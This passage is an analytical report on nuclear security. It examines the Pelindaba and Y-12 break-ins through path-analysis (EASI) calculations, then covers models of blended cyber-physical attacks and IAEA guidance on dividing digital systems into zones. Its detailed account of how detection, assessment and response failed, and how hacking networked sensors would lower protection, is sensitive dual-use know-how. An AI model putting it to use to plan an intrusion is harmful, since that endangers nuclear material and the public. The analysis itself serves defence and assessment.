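Rob Adam, Necsa's chief executive, hired a private investigator, who concluded instead that the raiders had planned carefully, had special training and inside help, and were probably after the uranium. The investigator's confidential 98-page report, completed in March 2009, remains unpublished. The Center for Public Integrity (2015) describes it in a shorter article published with *The Washington Post*, based on accounts from unnamed people who knew its contents. Bunn told the journalists that nobody breaks through a 10,000-volt fence to steal a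 mobile phone.

The evidence for inside knowledge is stronger than the evidence for a nuclear motive. Necsa said that the intruders had prior knowledge of the security measures. William Tobey, a senior US nuclear security official at the time, was unsure what they wanted but became convinced that an insider took part, partly because they found a hidden latch on the fire engine's ladder. But a former employee or contractor could have supplied this knowledge. The case for a nuclear motive is an inference from the intruders' skill, the risk they took and the apparent coordination of two teams. None of these accounts describes the intruders approaching the vault, and an emergency centre has computers that ordinary burglars could sell.

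In path analysis, the intruders' motive matters mainly for estimating how likely another attempt is. Whatever their motive, the four men crossed the fence without raising an alarm.

Officials disagree about whether the intruders could have taken the uranium. A former US intelligence official told the Center for Public Integrity that they "could have gotten the stuff" with more determination. Waldo Stumpf, a former senior official in South Africa's nuclear programme, said there was "no way" for unauthorized people to get into the vault, citing security upgrades at the site. An analyst would need the vault's delay and the guards' response time on the night of the raid to settle this, but neither side gave those figures.

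### Y-12, July 2012

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 fiscal year. At around 4:20 a.m. on 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut their way to the building that stores the highly enriched uranium, defaced it and beat on its wall with a hammer. Oak Ridge Today (2012) names them as Michael Walli, Greg Boertje-Obed and Megan Rice, who was an 82-year-old nun.

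The main public account is the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). It reports that the intruders cut three fences, while AIP's *Tough Questions on Weapons Lab Security Breach at House Hearing* reports four.

The alarms went off and the guards knew immediately, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. A fixed camera covering the place where the activists got in had been out of service for about six months. An officer inside the building checked with a movable camera instead, which the site's rules did not allow. The camera showed the activists cutting through the barriers, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.

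Guards who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers. They told the Inspector General's staff that these workers often arrived at night without notice. Site officials said that night work went through an approval process involving the guard contractor, and the Inspector General could not reconcile the two accounts.

The first officer to arrive took a phone call in his vehicle and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender. He did not draw his weapon, and he let them walk around and take things out of their backpacks. The activists remained unsecured until a supervisor arrived.

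### The two nights as path calculations

No path calculation for either site is public. According to Bunn, South Africa's security regulations did not yet include a design basis threat, so there was no official adversary to use in a path calculation for Pelindaba. The second column of the table therefore gives the assumptions an analyst would usually make.

| Input | Usual assumption | Pelindaba | Y-12 |
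|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Sensors react as often as they did in tests | An intruder disabled alarms at the fence | Alarms went off |
| Assessment | Operators look at each alarm and usually judge it correctly | Cameras recorded the four men, but nobody was watching | One camera was broken, and an officer missed the intruders on another |
| Communication | A genuine alarm reaches the response force | The first call for help came from the emergency centre | Supervisors used mobile phones instead of the shared radio system |
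| Response time | Guards set out as soon as they are called | Guards never engaged the four men | Nobody promptly sent an officer |
| Neutralization | Guards who arrive try to stop the adversary | Accounts of the second group conflict | The first officer did not secure the scene |

At Y-12, assessment failed, so the probability of detection was effectively zero even if sensing was perfect (1 × 0 = 0). If someone had known to enter that value, EASI would have given a probability of interruption of zero, which matches what happened.

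Two months earlier, a Department of Energy assessment had indicated a high probability of detecting intruders at Y-12. The Office of Inspector General did not dispute this but noted that the assessment covered only the alarm system. An analyst who used its result as the overall probability of detection would have left out the operators' role in detection.

At Pelindaba, guards alerted when the men crossed the fence would have had 45 minutes to respond before the men left. The walk to the fire station alone would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace. Without an alarm at the fence, the guards could not use this time, just as the barriers gave guards no useful time at the hypothetical site whose only sensor was inside the vault. But the 45 minutes doesn't show how long it would take to steal the uranium, since the men did not try to enter the vault.

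Exercises are supposed to supply realistic values for the guards' performance, but Y-12's exercises had a poor record. In 2004, the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that two guards had been allowed to see computer simulations of four test scenarios beforehand. In 2005, the office found that guards in Oak Ridge spent about 40 percent less time on combat refresher training than planned and signed attendance sheets for training they had not received. After the 2012 breach, it reviewed another case, in which an inspector had found a written test in a guard official's vehicle the day before officers were due to take it. An analyst who relied on such results would probably have overestimated the guards.

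### Nuisance alarms

A nuisance alarm is a sensor alarm with a harmless cause, such as an animal or the wind. In *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing, the chairman listed "chronic false alarms" among the problems at Y-12. A senior security official told the Inspector General that false alarms and too many temporary substitutes for broken equipment may have made the guards complacent.

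This explanation is plausible, though nobody measured the effect. Suppose a site has 200 nuisance alarms a day and one real intrusion in ten years. Its operators would receive about 730,000 nuisance alarms for every real one, and if they dismissed every alarm without looking, they would be wrong only once. They would learn from experience that looking is a waste of time.

Broken cameras add to the work. Where a camera was out of order, Y-12 sent officers to inspect alarms in person, which the department calls a compensatory measure. If each inspection takes ten minutes, 200 alarms a day take 33 hours of work, more than one officer could do working around the clock. Inspections also leave the guards less time to respond. In the three-layer example with a 15-minute response, five extra minutes to confirm each alarm would lower the probability of interruption from 0.66 to 0.48.

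Complacency can also affect every alarm on a path at once. Suppose three fences each have a perfect sensor, and operators judge 80 percent of alarms correctly. If the judgements are independent, the chance of missing an intruder at all three fences is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1 in 125. If the operators judge every alarm correctly on four nights out of five and dismiss every alarm on the fifth, the chance is 1 in 5. The average is 80 percent in both cases, so an analyst also needs to know whether the mistakes occur together.

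### Broken equipment

The Department of Energy required sites to start repairing critical security equipment within 24 hours. But Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant", a lower category that allowed longer delays, while Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, classed its own as critical. A senior contractor official at Y-12 said that even critical repairs took 5 to 10 days, and later admitted that that timeframe was only a goal.

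Repair time matters more as the number of devices grows. Suppose an area depends on ten cameras, and each works for a year on average before failing.

| Time to repair a camera | Share of the time when all ten work |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 97% |
| 10 days | 76% |
| 6 months | 2% |

Tests can also miss a fault. Y-12's staff checked only that each device was sending a signal, not that all its functions worked. The Office of Inspector General found that one device had a broken function that, if it had been working, would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the security zone. Nobody knew how long it had been broken.

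Some of the causes were decisions about money. The site had diverted maintenance workers to install a new $85 million security system, so repairs to the existing one fell behind. After being told to plan for lower spending, the guard contractor had reduced patrols and stopped the nightly ones inside the site. During construction, the National Nuclear Security Administration had dropped a planned barrier around the uranium building. One official defended this by saying the building itself was well protected, while others said the reason was cost. The Inspector General thought such barriers would have slowed or perhaps stopped the activists. Without timely assessment, the delay would have helped only if it gave a guard time to notice them.

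Federal and contractor managers received a daily list of broken equipment but did not work out how the faults together affected the protection of any area. EASI could have helped, because an analyst can enter zero for a sensor or camera that is out of service, recalculate the weakest path and see which repair is most urgent.

### What the method left out

Many of the failures on the two nights were therefore errors in the model's inputs. Taking better measurements, or recalculating after each breakdown, could have revealed them. Other problems lie in how analysts build the model.

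One assumption concerns the attackers' choice of target. An adversary sequence diagram for the theft of uranium leads to the vault, but the four men at Pelindaba went to the emergency control centre. If attackers took over the room from which staff call for help, they could reduce the chance of communication at every later layer. An analyst who drew only the paths to the vault would miss this. The centre needs its own diagram and a scenario in which attackers go there first.

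Brigadier General Sandra Finan led a review of the National Nuclear Security Administration's security organisation after the Y-12 breach. She told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that officials never examined lesser threats because they thought a site able to fight terrorists could deal with all of them. The guards at Y-12 had trained for combat, but the intruders were unarmed, looked like maintenance workers from a distance, and surrendered.

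Her criticism holds for the guards' response but not for detection, because terrorists can also cut fences quietly at night. Guards who dismissed the alarms set off by three activists might well have dismissed the same alarms set off by terrorists, so the breach also casts doubt on the site's protection against the adversary it had planned for.

Both sites also relied on a single group of people to interpret the alarms from many separate devices, so all the alarms could fail together. An analyst can allow for this by calculating the result for an alert crew and for an inattentive one, then weighting each by how often that kind of crew is likely to be on duty, though tests that the crew expects can't show how often that is.

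Two intrusions cannot show how often such failures happen. Both became notorious because the intruders got so far, while alarms that guards handle well rarely make the news. The cases also cannot be used to estimate how well the last barriers around the uranium would hold, because nobody seriously tried to breach them.

They also cannot show how much of the blame belongs to security culture, meaning the staff's habits and attitudes towards security. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog group, then US Deputy Secretary of Energy Daniel Poneman spoke of "a security culture of complacency" at Y-12. The silenced alarm fits that description, but the site also had broken cameras, fewer patrols and frequent false alarms, which an attentive crew would have struggled with too.

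### What changed afterwards

Necsa suspended six security staff, including the general manager of security, soon after the Pelindaba raid. South Africa's nuclear regulator said the evidence it had seen pointed to negligence by some security personnel. Sowetan reports that the regulator recommended increasing patrols, rotating control-room staff and clearing vegetation that blocked the view. The regulator also ordered a full review of the site's security.

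South Africa accepted larger upgrades only after the United States offered $8 million towards the cost and threatened to withhold fuel for a research reactor, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Necsa said it spent a further $1.4 million on a new perimeter fence, designed with help from Sandia National Laboratories, and on strengthening the emergency centre. The government refused US security software because it feared the software would give the Americans hidden access. Two people familiar with the arrangements told the Center that the vault building still had no full-time guard force of its own.

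When one of the Center's reporters visited in 2014, the new fingerprint scanners at the entrance were out of order, and a guard waved the reporter through a vehicle entrance on two days. According to a press release on allAfrica, Pelindaba had another security breach on 28 April 2012, which the regulator heard about only on 1 June.

At Y-12, managers reclassified the cameras as critical within 24 hours of the intrusion and began repairs. One repaired camera failed again within days. The site also took steps to reduce false alarms and began adding barriers around the uranium building.

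The government changed the management as well. Until the breach, one contractor had run the sensors and cameras and another had supplied the guards. Federal officials at the site had also believed they could no longer intervene over the repair backlog while compensatory measures were in place. Poneman told the committee that the department had ended the guard contractor's contract, put security under the site's main contractor and removed senior managers. The department also inspected Y-12 using force-on-force exercises and tests held with little or no notice, which can give a better idea of how guards behave on an ordinary night.

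Problems remained after these changes. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* describes a later Inspector General report on more than $50 million of new security equipment at the site. POGO quotes a finding that the system was so poor that project managers and outside experts saw a need for "extensive reengineering".

At the 2013 hearing, Representative Diana DeGette complained that every few years the department had an incident, responded strongly, went through a quiet period, and then relaxed the rules until the next incident. Finan had found much the same problems as earlier reviews. She said that staff had treated those reviews' findings as items to close as quickly as possible, and that middle managers had kept warnings from reaching senior leaders.

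## How is a cyber attack on the protection system put into the calculation?

Y-12's cameras and alarms failed to protect the site because of slow repairs and bad habits. An attacker who got into the network behind them could cause similar failures on purpose and time them for an armed assault. This is a blended attack, which *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration* (MacDonald, Clements and colleagues, 2013) describes as one in which an adversary works in one domain to reduce the system's effectiveness in another. Analysts can represent it in EASI by changing the inputs, much as they do for an insider's help, but estimating how likely the hack is to succeed is harder.

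### Which inputs depend on computers

*Cyber-Physical Tabletop Exercise for Small Modular Reactor Facilities* (Evans, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical reactor site whose electronic protection includes sensors, access-control devices, magnetic locks and two alarm stations, one of them off site. Which part of the timeline changes depends on which of these systems fails.

| Digital system | Its job | EASI inputs that change if it fails |
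|---|---|---|
| Sensors and alarm displays | Alerting the operator | Probability of detection |
| Cameras | Letting the operator judge an alarm and follow the intruder | Probability of detection, response time |
| Badge readers and electronic locks | Keeping unauthorized people out | Task time, probability of detection |
| Radios and telephones | Calling and directing the guards | Probability of communication, response time |

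Cameras affect both detection and response time, because guards need to know where to go as well as that someone has broken in. *Defensive Cybersecurity Architecture Design Using Force-on-Force Cyber-Physical Modeling* (Maccarone, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of one protection function depending on another. In the three-layer example with a 15-minute response, three extra minutes of searching would lower the probability of interruption from 0.66 to 0.55.

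A cyber attack cannot shorten every delay. A thick wall or a purely mechanical lock takes just as long to get through after the network has failed, but an electronically locked door may take no time at all.

A network can also connect many devices, whereas an insider may control only one or two. In the three-layer example, losing the portal sensor alone still leaves a probability of interruption of 0.30. If one network carries the alarms from both the fence and the portal, a single cyber attack on that network can lower the probability to less than 0.01.

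In *Critical Infrastructure Systems of Systems Assessment Methodology*, a Sandia study, DePoy, Phelan and colleagues (2006) modelled a water utility with several unstaffed sites. They concluded that a skilled hacker working with a moderately skilled, non-violent team might do as well as a highly skilled team of violent terrorists, because with the sensors off the intruders could take as long as they liked. This did not apply to sites staffed around the clock, where people can still notice an intruder when the electronics fail.

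### Removing what the network controls

Gordon and Wyss used the three-layer example to compare two ways of adding a hacker to EASI. They assumed that the attackers know whether the cyber attack worked before they start the physical attack, and that a successful hacker can completely defeat everything the network controls. They also assumed that guards who arrive in time always win, so system effectiveness equals the probability of interruption.

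In their bounding approach, the analyst sets the detection and delay of every element under the network's control to zero and runs EASI again. The result is the physical effectiveness, P_EP, of what remains. The analyst separately estimates the cyber effectiveness, P_EC, which is the chance that the network keeps the hacker out. The attackers succeed only if they defeat both, so

system effectiveness = 1 − (1 − P_EP) × (1 − P_EC)

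Suppose the guards need 30 minutes and one network controls both the sensor and the delay at the fence. Without a cyber attack, the probability of interruption is 0.215. With the fence removed, a first alarm can come only at the portal or the vault:

- The portal sensor detects 70 percent of intruders, and guards called then arrive in time in 13 percent of cases, which contributes 0.093.
- The vault sensor contributes less than 0.001.

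Physical effectiveness is therefore 0.093. If the network keeps out 10 percent of hackers, system effectiveness is 1 − (0.907 × 0.9) = 0.18, and attackers do better with the hack than without it. If the network keeps out 25 percent, system effectiveness is 0.32, and they do better to climb the fence without hacking the network. The two options are equal when the network keeps out about 13 percent. These figures and the others below for the three-layer site are new calculations from Gordon and Wyss's inputs, not results they published.

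Gordon and Wyss also gave the site a second network, which controls the portal and vault sensors. They assumed that this network was harder to break into than the first, and that breaking into both was harder still. They calculated the cyber effectiveness values with simple formulas, which they chose arbitrarily to show how the method behaves.

| Attack | P_EP | System effectiveness if the first network's P_EC is 0.10 | System effectiveness if it is 0.25 |
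|---|---|---|---|
| Physical only | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| First network, then physical | 0.093 | 0.184 | 0.320 |
| Second network, then physical | 0.150 | 0.487 | 0.573 |
| Both networks, then physical | 0 | 0.457 | 0.623 |

Hacking both networks leaves the site with no detection, but it is never the attackers' best choice here because the hack is too likely to fail. As the first network's security improves, the weakest path changes from hacking that network to a purely physical attack.

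Better physical protection makes hacking more attractive. If the guards at the same site need 15 minutes to respond instead of 30, attackers gain from hacking the fence network if its cyber effectiveness is below about 0.28. In their own runs, Gordon and Wyss also found that adversaries had little reason to add the complexity of a cyber attack where detection was poor at every layer, so a site gains little from securing its networks while neglecting its fences, or the reverse.

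The same multiplication works for an intruder who breaks into a building to reach a computer and then attacks the network from there. DePoy and colleagues calculate the combined effectiveness for each place from which someone could attack the network, and take the lowest value.

### Scaling the inputs instead

Gordon and Wyss's second method, the expected-value approach, needs only one EASI run for each attack. For each element the network controls, the analyst multiplies both the detection probability and the task time by the cyber effectiveness. If the fence network keeps out 25 percent of hackers, the fence's detection probability becomes 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, and its task time falls from one minute to 15 seconds. With a 30-minute response, the probability of interruption is then 0.12.

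Gordon and Wyss preferred the bounding approach for two reasons. Setting an element to zero shows how much the site depends on it, so managers can avoid paying to protect one that makes little difference. The approach also lets the analyst compare cyber-assisted attacks with a purely physical one. Under the expected-value approach, the cyber-assisted attack always scores lower, so the analyst can never find a point at which attackers would give up on hacking.

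They did not claim that either method gave more correct values, and advised using the same method for all facilities being compared. In later work at Sandia, DePoy and colleagues abandoned the expected-value approach and took the lower of the physical-only score and the bounding score as the site's effectiveness against physical attack. They valued the bounding approach partly because analysts and customers could easily understand its results.

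### What if the hack fails and nobody notices?

The bounding formula counts every failed hack as a defeated attack. That is reasonable if the attempt alerts the site and the attackers give up. But a hack may fail without anyone at the site noticing. Gordon and Wyss assume that the attackers know it failed, so the attackers could still attack the site with its protection system intact. Wyss, Sholander and colleagues, in *Identifying and Defeating Blended Cyber-Physical Security Threats*, acknowledge that an adversary whose first stage fails can still make a purely physical or purely cyber attack. Their calculation compares these as alternatives in advance, but doesn't add the chance that the adversary falls back on one of them after the first stage fails.

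With a 30-minute response and a fence network that keeps out 25 percent of hackers, attackers who fall back on the physical plan face one of two sites. In 75 percent of cases the fence is disabled and the probability of interruption is 0.093. In the other 25 percent everything works and it is 0.215. The average is

(0.75 × 0.093) + (0.25 × 0.215) = 0.12

The bounding formula gives 0.32, more than twice as much. How far it overstates the protection depends on how many of the failed attempts expose the plot.

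| Share of failed hacks that expose the plot and stop the attack | Chance of stopping the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| One quarter | 0.17 |
| Half | 0.22 |
| All | 0.32 |

The difference could affect how a site spends its money. If attackers must commit to one plan, raising the fence network's cyber effectiveness above 0.13 achieves nothing, because they would already prefer the purely physical attack. If they can fall back on the physical attack unnoticed after a failed hack, every improvement to the network helps until it keeps out every hacker. They would also always try the hack first, since failing would not leave them worse off.

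In this example, the hack is worth trying for the attackers only if it is at least about six times as likely to succeed as to expose their plot. A site could therefore deter them by monitoring its network closely as well as by making the network harder to enter.

The abandoned expected-value approach also gives 0.12, because EASI's result is linear in each detection probability. Scaling one sensor's detection probability by the cyber effectiveness therefore gives the same result as averaging the cases in which the hack works and fails. The approach cannot identify a point where attackers stop hacking, which is correct if a failed attempt does not hurt them. It is less accurate when one network controls several sensors, because it treats their failures as independent. Suppose a network with a cyber effectiveness of 0.5 controls all three sensors, and the guards need 15 minutes. Scaling the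 inputs gives a probability of interruption of 0.37, but averaging the cases in which the hack works and fails gives 0.33.

Unnoticed attackers can also try more than once. If a network has a 0.75 probability of stopping each attempt and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 94 percent chance of getting in. But the 0.75 might instead be the probability that the network has no weakness this attacker could use, in which case repeating the same attempt doesn't help. An analyst who enters a single number for cyber effectiveness has to decide whether it covers one attempt or a campaign lasting months.

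### Treating the hacker as another insider

*The Treatment of Blended Attacks in Nuclear Security Effectiveness Assessments*, written in 2015 by Snell of Sandia and Rivers of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, proposed a fuller method. They built it from techniques the IAEA already taught, because learning separate cyber and physical methods was a lot of work for evaluators. Analysts first evaluate the site against outsiders, insiders and the two together. They then identify the critical elements, have cyber specialists check whether a hacker could defeat them, and put the results back into the evaluation.

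An element is critical if compromising it would lower the system's effectiveness below the level the regulator accepts. Sometimes this is obvious, as when a site has only one communication link to its off-site guards. Otherwise, analysts can use their earlier study of collusion, since a technician who tampers with a device may do the same damage as someone who attacks it through the network. Test plans and contingency plans may also show which equipment the site depends on.

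Suppose a regulator required a probability of interruption of at least 0.50 at the three-layer site with a 15-minute response. The portal sensor, the portal door and the vault door would be critical, because losing any one of them would bring the probability below 0.50, but the vault sensor would not be critical. Snell and Rivers also consider how small a reduction in performance would be enough to miss the requirement. A hacker would not have to disable the portal sensor completely, because lowering its detection probability from 0.70 to just under 0.40 would be enough.

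This step keeps the work manageable, because US inspectors had found as many as 2,500 relevant digital devices at a single site. But checking elements one at a time can miss a dangerous combination. If the regulator required only 0.25, neither the fence sensor nor the portal sensor would be critical on its own, yet losing both would leave the site with almost no timely detection.

For each critical element, physical and cyber specialists draw diagrams of the ways it could fail. One kind of diagram, an attack tree, breaks a goal such as defeating a badge check into the steps that could achieve it. The specialists can give each sequence of steps a cost, time or difficulty to judge which would appeal most to an adversary.

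Snell and Rivers then add the hacker to the scenario as another insider, with access, authority and knowledge, who can work with real insiders or armed outsiders. This fits sites that keep their security network separate from the internet, because a real insider could connect the two. They divide the attack into a long, quiet preparation and a short, open assault:

total effectiveness = 1 − (1 − P_DS) × (1 − P_EO)

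P_DS is the probability of detecting the plot during the preparation, and P_EO is the system's effectiveness during the assault, after the preparation has weakened it. The same formula applies to an insider whose plot may be detected before an armed attack.

Snell and Rivers's formula has the same form as Gordon and Wyss's, but its first term counts only detection, so it leaves out hacks that fail unnoticed. Gordon and Wyss's formula overestimates the site's protection, while Snell and Rivers's slightly underestimates it because P_EO assumes that all the preparation succeeded. Suppose attackers try to hack the fence network at the three-layer site with a 30-minute response. The site detects 10 percent of these plots, 15 percent of the hacks fail unnoticed, and 75 percent succeed. Snell and Rivers's formula gives 0.18, Gordon and Wyss's gives 0.32, and averaging over all three outcomes gives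 0.20.

Attackers who prepare more weaken the site further, but someone is also more likely to discover the plot. The table gives the chance of stopping the attack at the three-layer site with a 15-minute response, for two levels of risk in each network intrusion.

| Sensors disabled beforehand | 20% chance of exposure per intrusion | 40% chance of exposure per intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
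| Portal | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Portal and fence, on separate networks | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Portal and fence, on one network | 0.21 | 0.40 |

When the sensors are on separate networks, attackers who face the higher risk do best to disable only the portal sensor. If one network carries both sensors, they can disable both while taking the risk of only one intrusion. Separating the networks raises the site's lowest score from 0.21 to 0.36 at the lower risk, and from 0.40 to 0.58 at the higher one. This improvement is one argument for dividing digital systems into security zones.

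The chance of detecting a cyber attack during preparation depends on what staff check. A device controlled by a hacker could pass a test like the one at Y-12, which checked only for a signal.

Snell and Rivers keep the difficulty or cost of the cyber work as a separate measure, M_C, and rank scenarios by the pair of values. This avoids turning difficulty into a doubtful probability, but analysts must still judge how to rank two scenarios when one is more damaging and the other is easier to carry out. Snell and Rivers recognize that no such evaluation can cover every way of attacking a complex system, and recommend using theirs alongside basic cyber security regulations.

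### A camera attack at an invented research reactor

*Effectiveness evaluation of a nuclear facility security system under a cyber-physical attack* (Tavares, Albuquerque and Giozza, University of Brasilia, 2022) analyzes a blended attack on a whole site. The site is a hypothetical research institute with a reactor inside a double fence. The attackers are five armed saboteurs, and the guards need 150 seconds to respond. An adversary sequence diagram gives 36 paths. The study uses the fixed-time method and takes the effectiveness of the weakest path as the site's score.

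The score was 0.90 with everything working. In the second case, a cyber attacker made the reactor area's cameras show normal images, leaving only patrols and guards in watchtowers to spot intruders. Tavares and colleagues modeled this by lowering the detection probability at the double fence from 0.8 to 0.02. They left the response time unchanged, and the score fell to 0.54.

The two scores are consistent. If effectiveness is 0.90 with a fence detection probability of 0.8, the probability of timely detection elsewhere on the path must be about 0.55. When fence detection drops to 0.02, the site relies almost entirely on that other detection. The result depends heavily on the 0.02, which is an assumption about how well people would notice intruders without the cameras. If they detected 20 percent, the score would be about 0.63. The score could be lower than 0.54 if the guards also needed longer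 to find the saboteurs.

Tavares and colleagues took their probability of neutralization, 0.99, from an earlier calculation for 12 guards against five attackers, although their own site has only 10 guards. A lower value would reduce both scores by the same proportion, so the 40 percent fall would not change.

The study assumes that the cyber attack works, so 0.54 is the site's effectiveness after a successful hack. Under Gordon and Wyss's formula, attackers would prefer the hack to a purely physical attack until the camera network's cyber effectiveness reached about 0.78. The corresponding threshold for the fence network at the three-layer site with slow guards is 0.13. The reactor site's physical protection is so good that even an unlikely hack could be worth trying.

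### Can anyone estimate the chance that a hack succeeds?

A site can test a fence sensor by sending people over the fence and counting the alarms, and similar climbers will probably set it off about as often next month. The results of a network test are harder to generalize. If the testers fail to get in, a more skilled team might still find a weakness, and an attacker who knows of one may be able to exploit it every time until someone fixes it.

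DePoy and colleagues tried to get usable numbers from expert judgement. They sorted cyber attackers into six categories by funding, skill, physical access, patience and other attributes. They also graded the network's defences, such as passwords and limits on remote access. For each combination of attacker and defences, they set out how strongly the evidence supported different ranges for the attacker's chance of success.

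For example, for the best password practice against attackers in the third category, they gave a weight of 0.6 to the attacker's chance of success being between 0 and 0.3, and 0.4 to it being between 0.3 and 0.7. The weighted averages of the lower and upper ends are 0.12 and 0.46. They multiplied such intervals for every defence along a route through an example network, which gave the attacker an overall chance of success between 0.02 and 0.30. Cyber effectiveness is one minus that chance, so it was between 0.70 and 0.98.

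The first two columns of the table give their results for the four most capable categories. The other columns give the probability of interruption calculated from these intervals for the three-layer site with a 15-minute response. The calculation assumes that a failed hack goes unnoticed and that the attackers then attack anyway.

| Attackers | Cyber effectiveness | If the network controls only the fence | If it controls all three sensors |
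|---|---|---|---|
| I: hundreds of people, high skill, years or decades | 0 | 0.52 | 0 |
| II: many small groups, medium skill, years | 0.12–0.68 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.08–0.45 |
| III: tens of people, medium skill, months | 0.70–0.98 | 0.62–0.66 | 0.46–0.64 |
| IV: tens of people, high skill but little physical access, months | 0.90–1.00 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.59–0.66 |

The intervals show the uncertainty, and the choice of attacker clearly matters a great deal, but the weights are still opinions. Multiplying them also assumes that success against one defence doesn't change the probability of success against the next, whereas someone who can subvert an employee might get past several at once. The public design basis threat doesn't specify which category of attacker to use.

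Specialists have since become more openly doubtful. Wyss and colleagues said that techniques for evaluating cyber security were less developed than those for physical security. In *Cyber Security Consequence Prioritized Design via Simulation* (2024), Hahn, Beauchaine and Gray write that it has been "exceedingly difficult" to demonstrate the security of industrial control systems with repeatable accuracy. In *Cyber-Physical Attack* (2026), a set of slides for Sandia, Hahn says that neither the likelihood of an attack nor its chance of success can be assessed quantitatively.

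Sandia's recent work therefore concentrates on the effects of cyber attacks. In Evans and colleagues' tabletop exercise, referees decided whether the adversary was capable of a proposed cyber attack, but did not assign the attack a probability. Maccarone and colleagues used Dante, a combat simulation, to find out how much different cyber failures would matter.

The three-layer site shows why this can be enough for some decisions. If a network controls only the fence, the probability of interruption is between 0.52 and 0.66 whatever the chance that a hack succeeds, unless a hack also exposes the plot. A regulator who required 0.50 could accept the site without knowing that chance. If one network controls all three sensors, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.66. Dividing the sensors among separate networks, or giving one sensor a backup that no network controls, may then be a better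 use of money than estimating the chance of a successful hack more precisely.

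## What do IAEA guidance and US rules require against blended attacks?

IAEA guidance and US rules both rely on dividing digital systems into separate networks to limit the damage from a hack. The IAEA also wants states and operators to prepare for blended attacks, but neither its guidance nor the public US rules set a minimum probability of stopping one.

### One recommendation and three guides

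The IAEA's basic recommendation, in paragraph 4.10 of its 2011 physical protection recommendations (INFCIRC/225/Revision 5), is that sites should protect the computer systems they use for physical protection, nuclear safety and material accounting against compromise. This protection should be consistent with the threat assessment or design basis threat. The paragraph lists cyber attack, manipulation and falsification as examples of compromise, but does not mention hacking combined with a physical assault.

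Three later publications in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series (NSS) supply the detail:

- NSS 42-G, the IAEA's *Computer Security for Nuclear Security* (2021), covers the responsibilities of governments, regulators and operators, for radioactive sources and smuggled material as well as nuclear facilities.
- NSS 17-T (Rev. 1), the IAEA's *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021), gives operators a method for ranking and separating all the digital systems at a facility.
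- NSS 33-T (2018) adds detail on instrumentation and control systems, such as those that operate a reactor.

None of these is binding on states. An annex to NSS 42-G contains suggested text to supplement paragraph 4.10 until the IAEA revises its recommendations, but annexes in this series are not an integral part of the guidance.

### From functions to security levels

The method in NSS 17-T starts with functions rather than devices. A facility function is a set of actions the site needs to carry out. The IAEA's three examples of functions important to security are detecting and assessing intruders at a critical detection point, controlling access to the most sensitive material and areas, and communicating with the response force.

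The operator lists the functions without considering what equipment performs them, then ranks them by the consequences of failure. EASI could help rank them for attacks by outsiders, though the IAEA does not prescribe this calculation. In the three-layer example with a 15-minute response, the portal's door and sensor would rank highest and the vault sensor lowest. The ranking could differ for insiders, because the vault sensor may be the first to detect someone with access to the rest of the site.

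The ranking also depends on how quickly the guards respond. If they took 20 minutes instead of 15, guards responding to the portal sensor would on average arrive a minute too late, and the fence sensor would become the last one that could alert them in time. The fence sensor's network might then need stronger protection, even though the computers had not changed.

The operator also has to consider how each function could fail. In the worst case, an attacker can make the system behave in any way without staff noticing. A failure that staff notice is less serious, because they can then post a guard in place of a failed sensor.

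An attacker can also reach a more important system through a less important one. For example, badge readers may get their list of authorized staff from a personnel database, so someone who can alter the database may be able to get through the door. One device may also serve both safety and security. The IAEA's example is a radiation detector that protects workers and also detects stolen material. Its failure might have limited safety consequences but serious security consequences, so the operator should rank it by its security role.

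Each function then gets a security level from 1 to 5. Level 1 has the strictest requirements and should apply to the fewest functions. Levels 1 to 3 contain sensitive digital assets, the IAEA's term for computer-based systems with an important role in safety or security. Levels 4 and 5 contain other systems, such as those in a corporate office. Monitoring these other systems still helps, because staff who detect an attack there may be able to contain it before it reaches the alarms.

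### From systems to zones

Next, the operator assigns the functions to systems and groups the systems into security zones. Ideally, each system performs one function and belongs to one zone. All systems in a zone have the strictest security level that any function in the zone requires.

Systems in the same zone trust one another, and the IAEA warns that no computer security measure can effectively monitor or protect their internal communications against cyber attack. The operator therefore puts controls at the zone's boundary, such as locked cabinets, firewalls, and data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. The guidance allows only essential connections, and only between zones at the same or adjacent security levels. The system at the stricter level should normally start the connection. For example, a badge system would fetch the staff list from the personnel database and check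 it, instead of letting the database send changes at any time. Memory sticks and technicians' laptops also count as connections.

Systems that hold secrets typically accept information from less protected levels but do not send information to those levels.

The table shows what zones can achieve at the three-layer site with a 15-minute response if a hacker disables every sensor in the one zone whose loss does the most damage. The figures are new calculations from Gordon and Wyss's inputs.

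| Arrangement of the sensors | Probability of interruption after losing the worst zone |
|---|---|
| All three in one zone | 0 |
| Fence and portal in one zone, vault in another | less than 0.01 |
| Each in its own zone | 0.30 |
| Each in its own zone, plus a guard at the portal who detects half of all intruders | 0.55 |

The table leaves out the alarm display, which usually receives signals from every sensor. If a hacker controls the display, separating the sensors may achieve nothing unless a second alarm station receives the signals independently.

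The IAEA acknowledges that physical protection systems are difficult to divide, because operators may not be able to obtain systems that separate the functions, and a single system may run through areas with different security levels. This makes the method hard to apply to the alarm and access-control systems that matter most in a blended attack.

### Testing the result

After choosing the zones and controls, the operator tests them against attack scenarios. Analysts can use an attack tree to check whether each attack would fail, or whether staff would detect it and respond before the attacker reached the objective. This applies the principle of timely detection to cyber attacks. The IAEA suggests judging the whole programme by its lowest effectiveness across all credible scenarios, much as path analysts judge a site by its weakest path.

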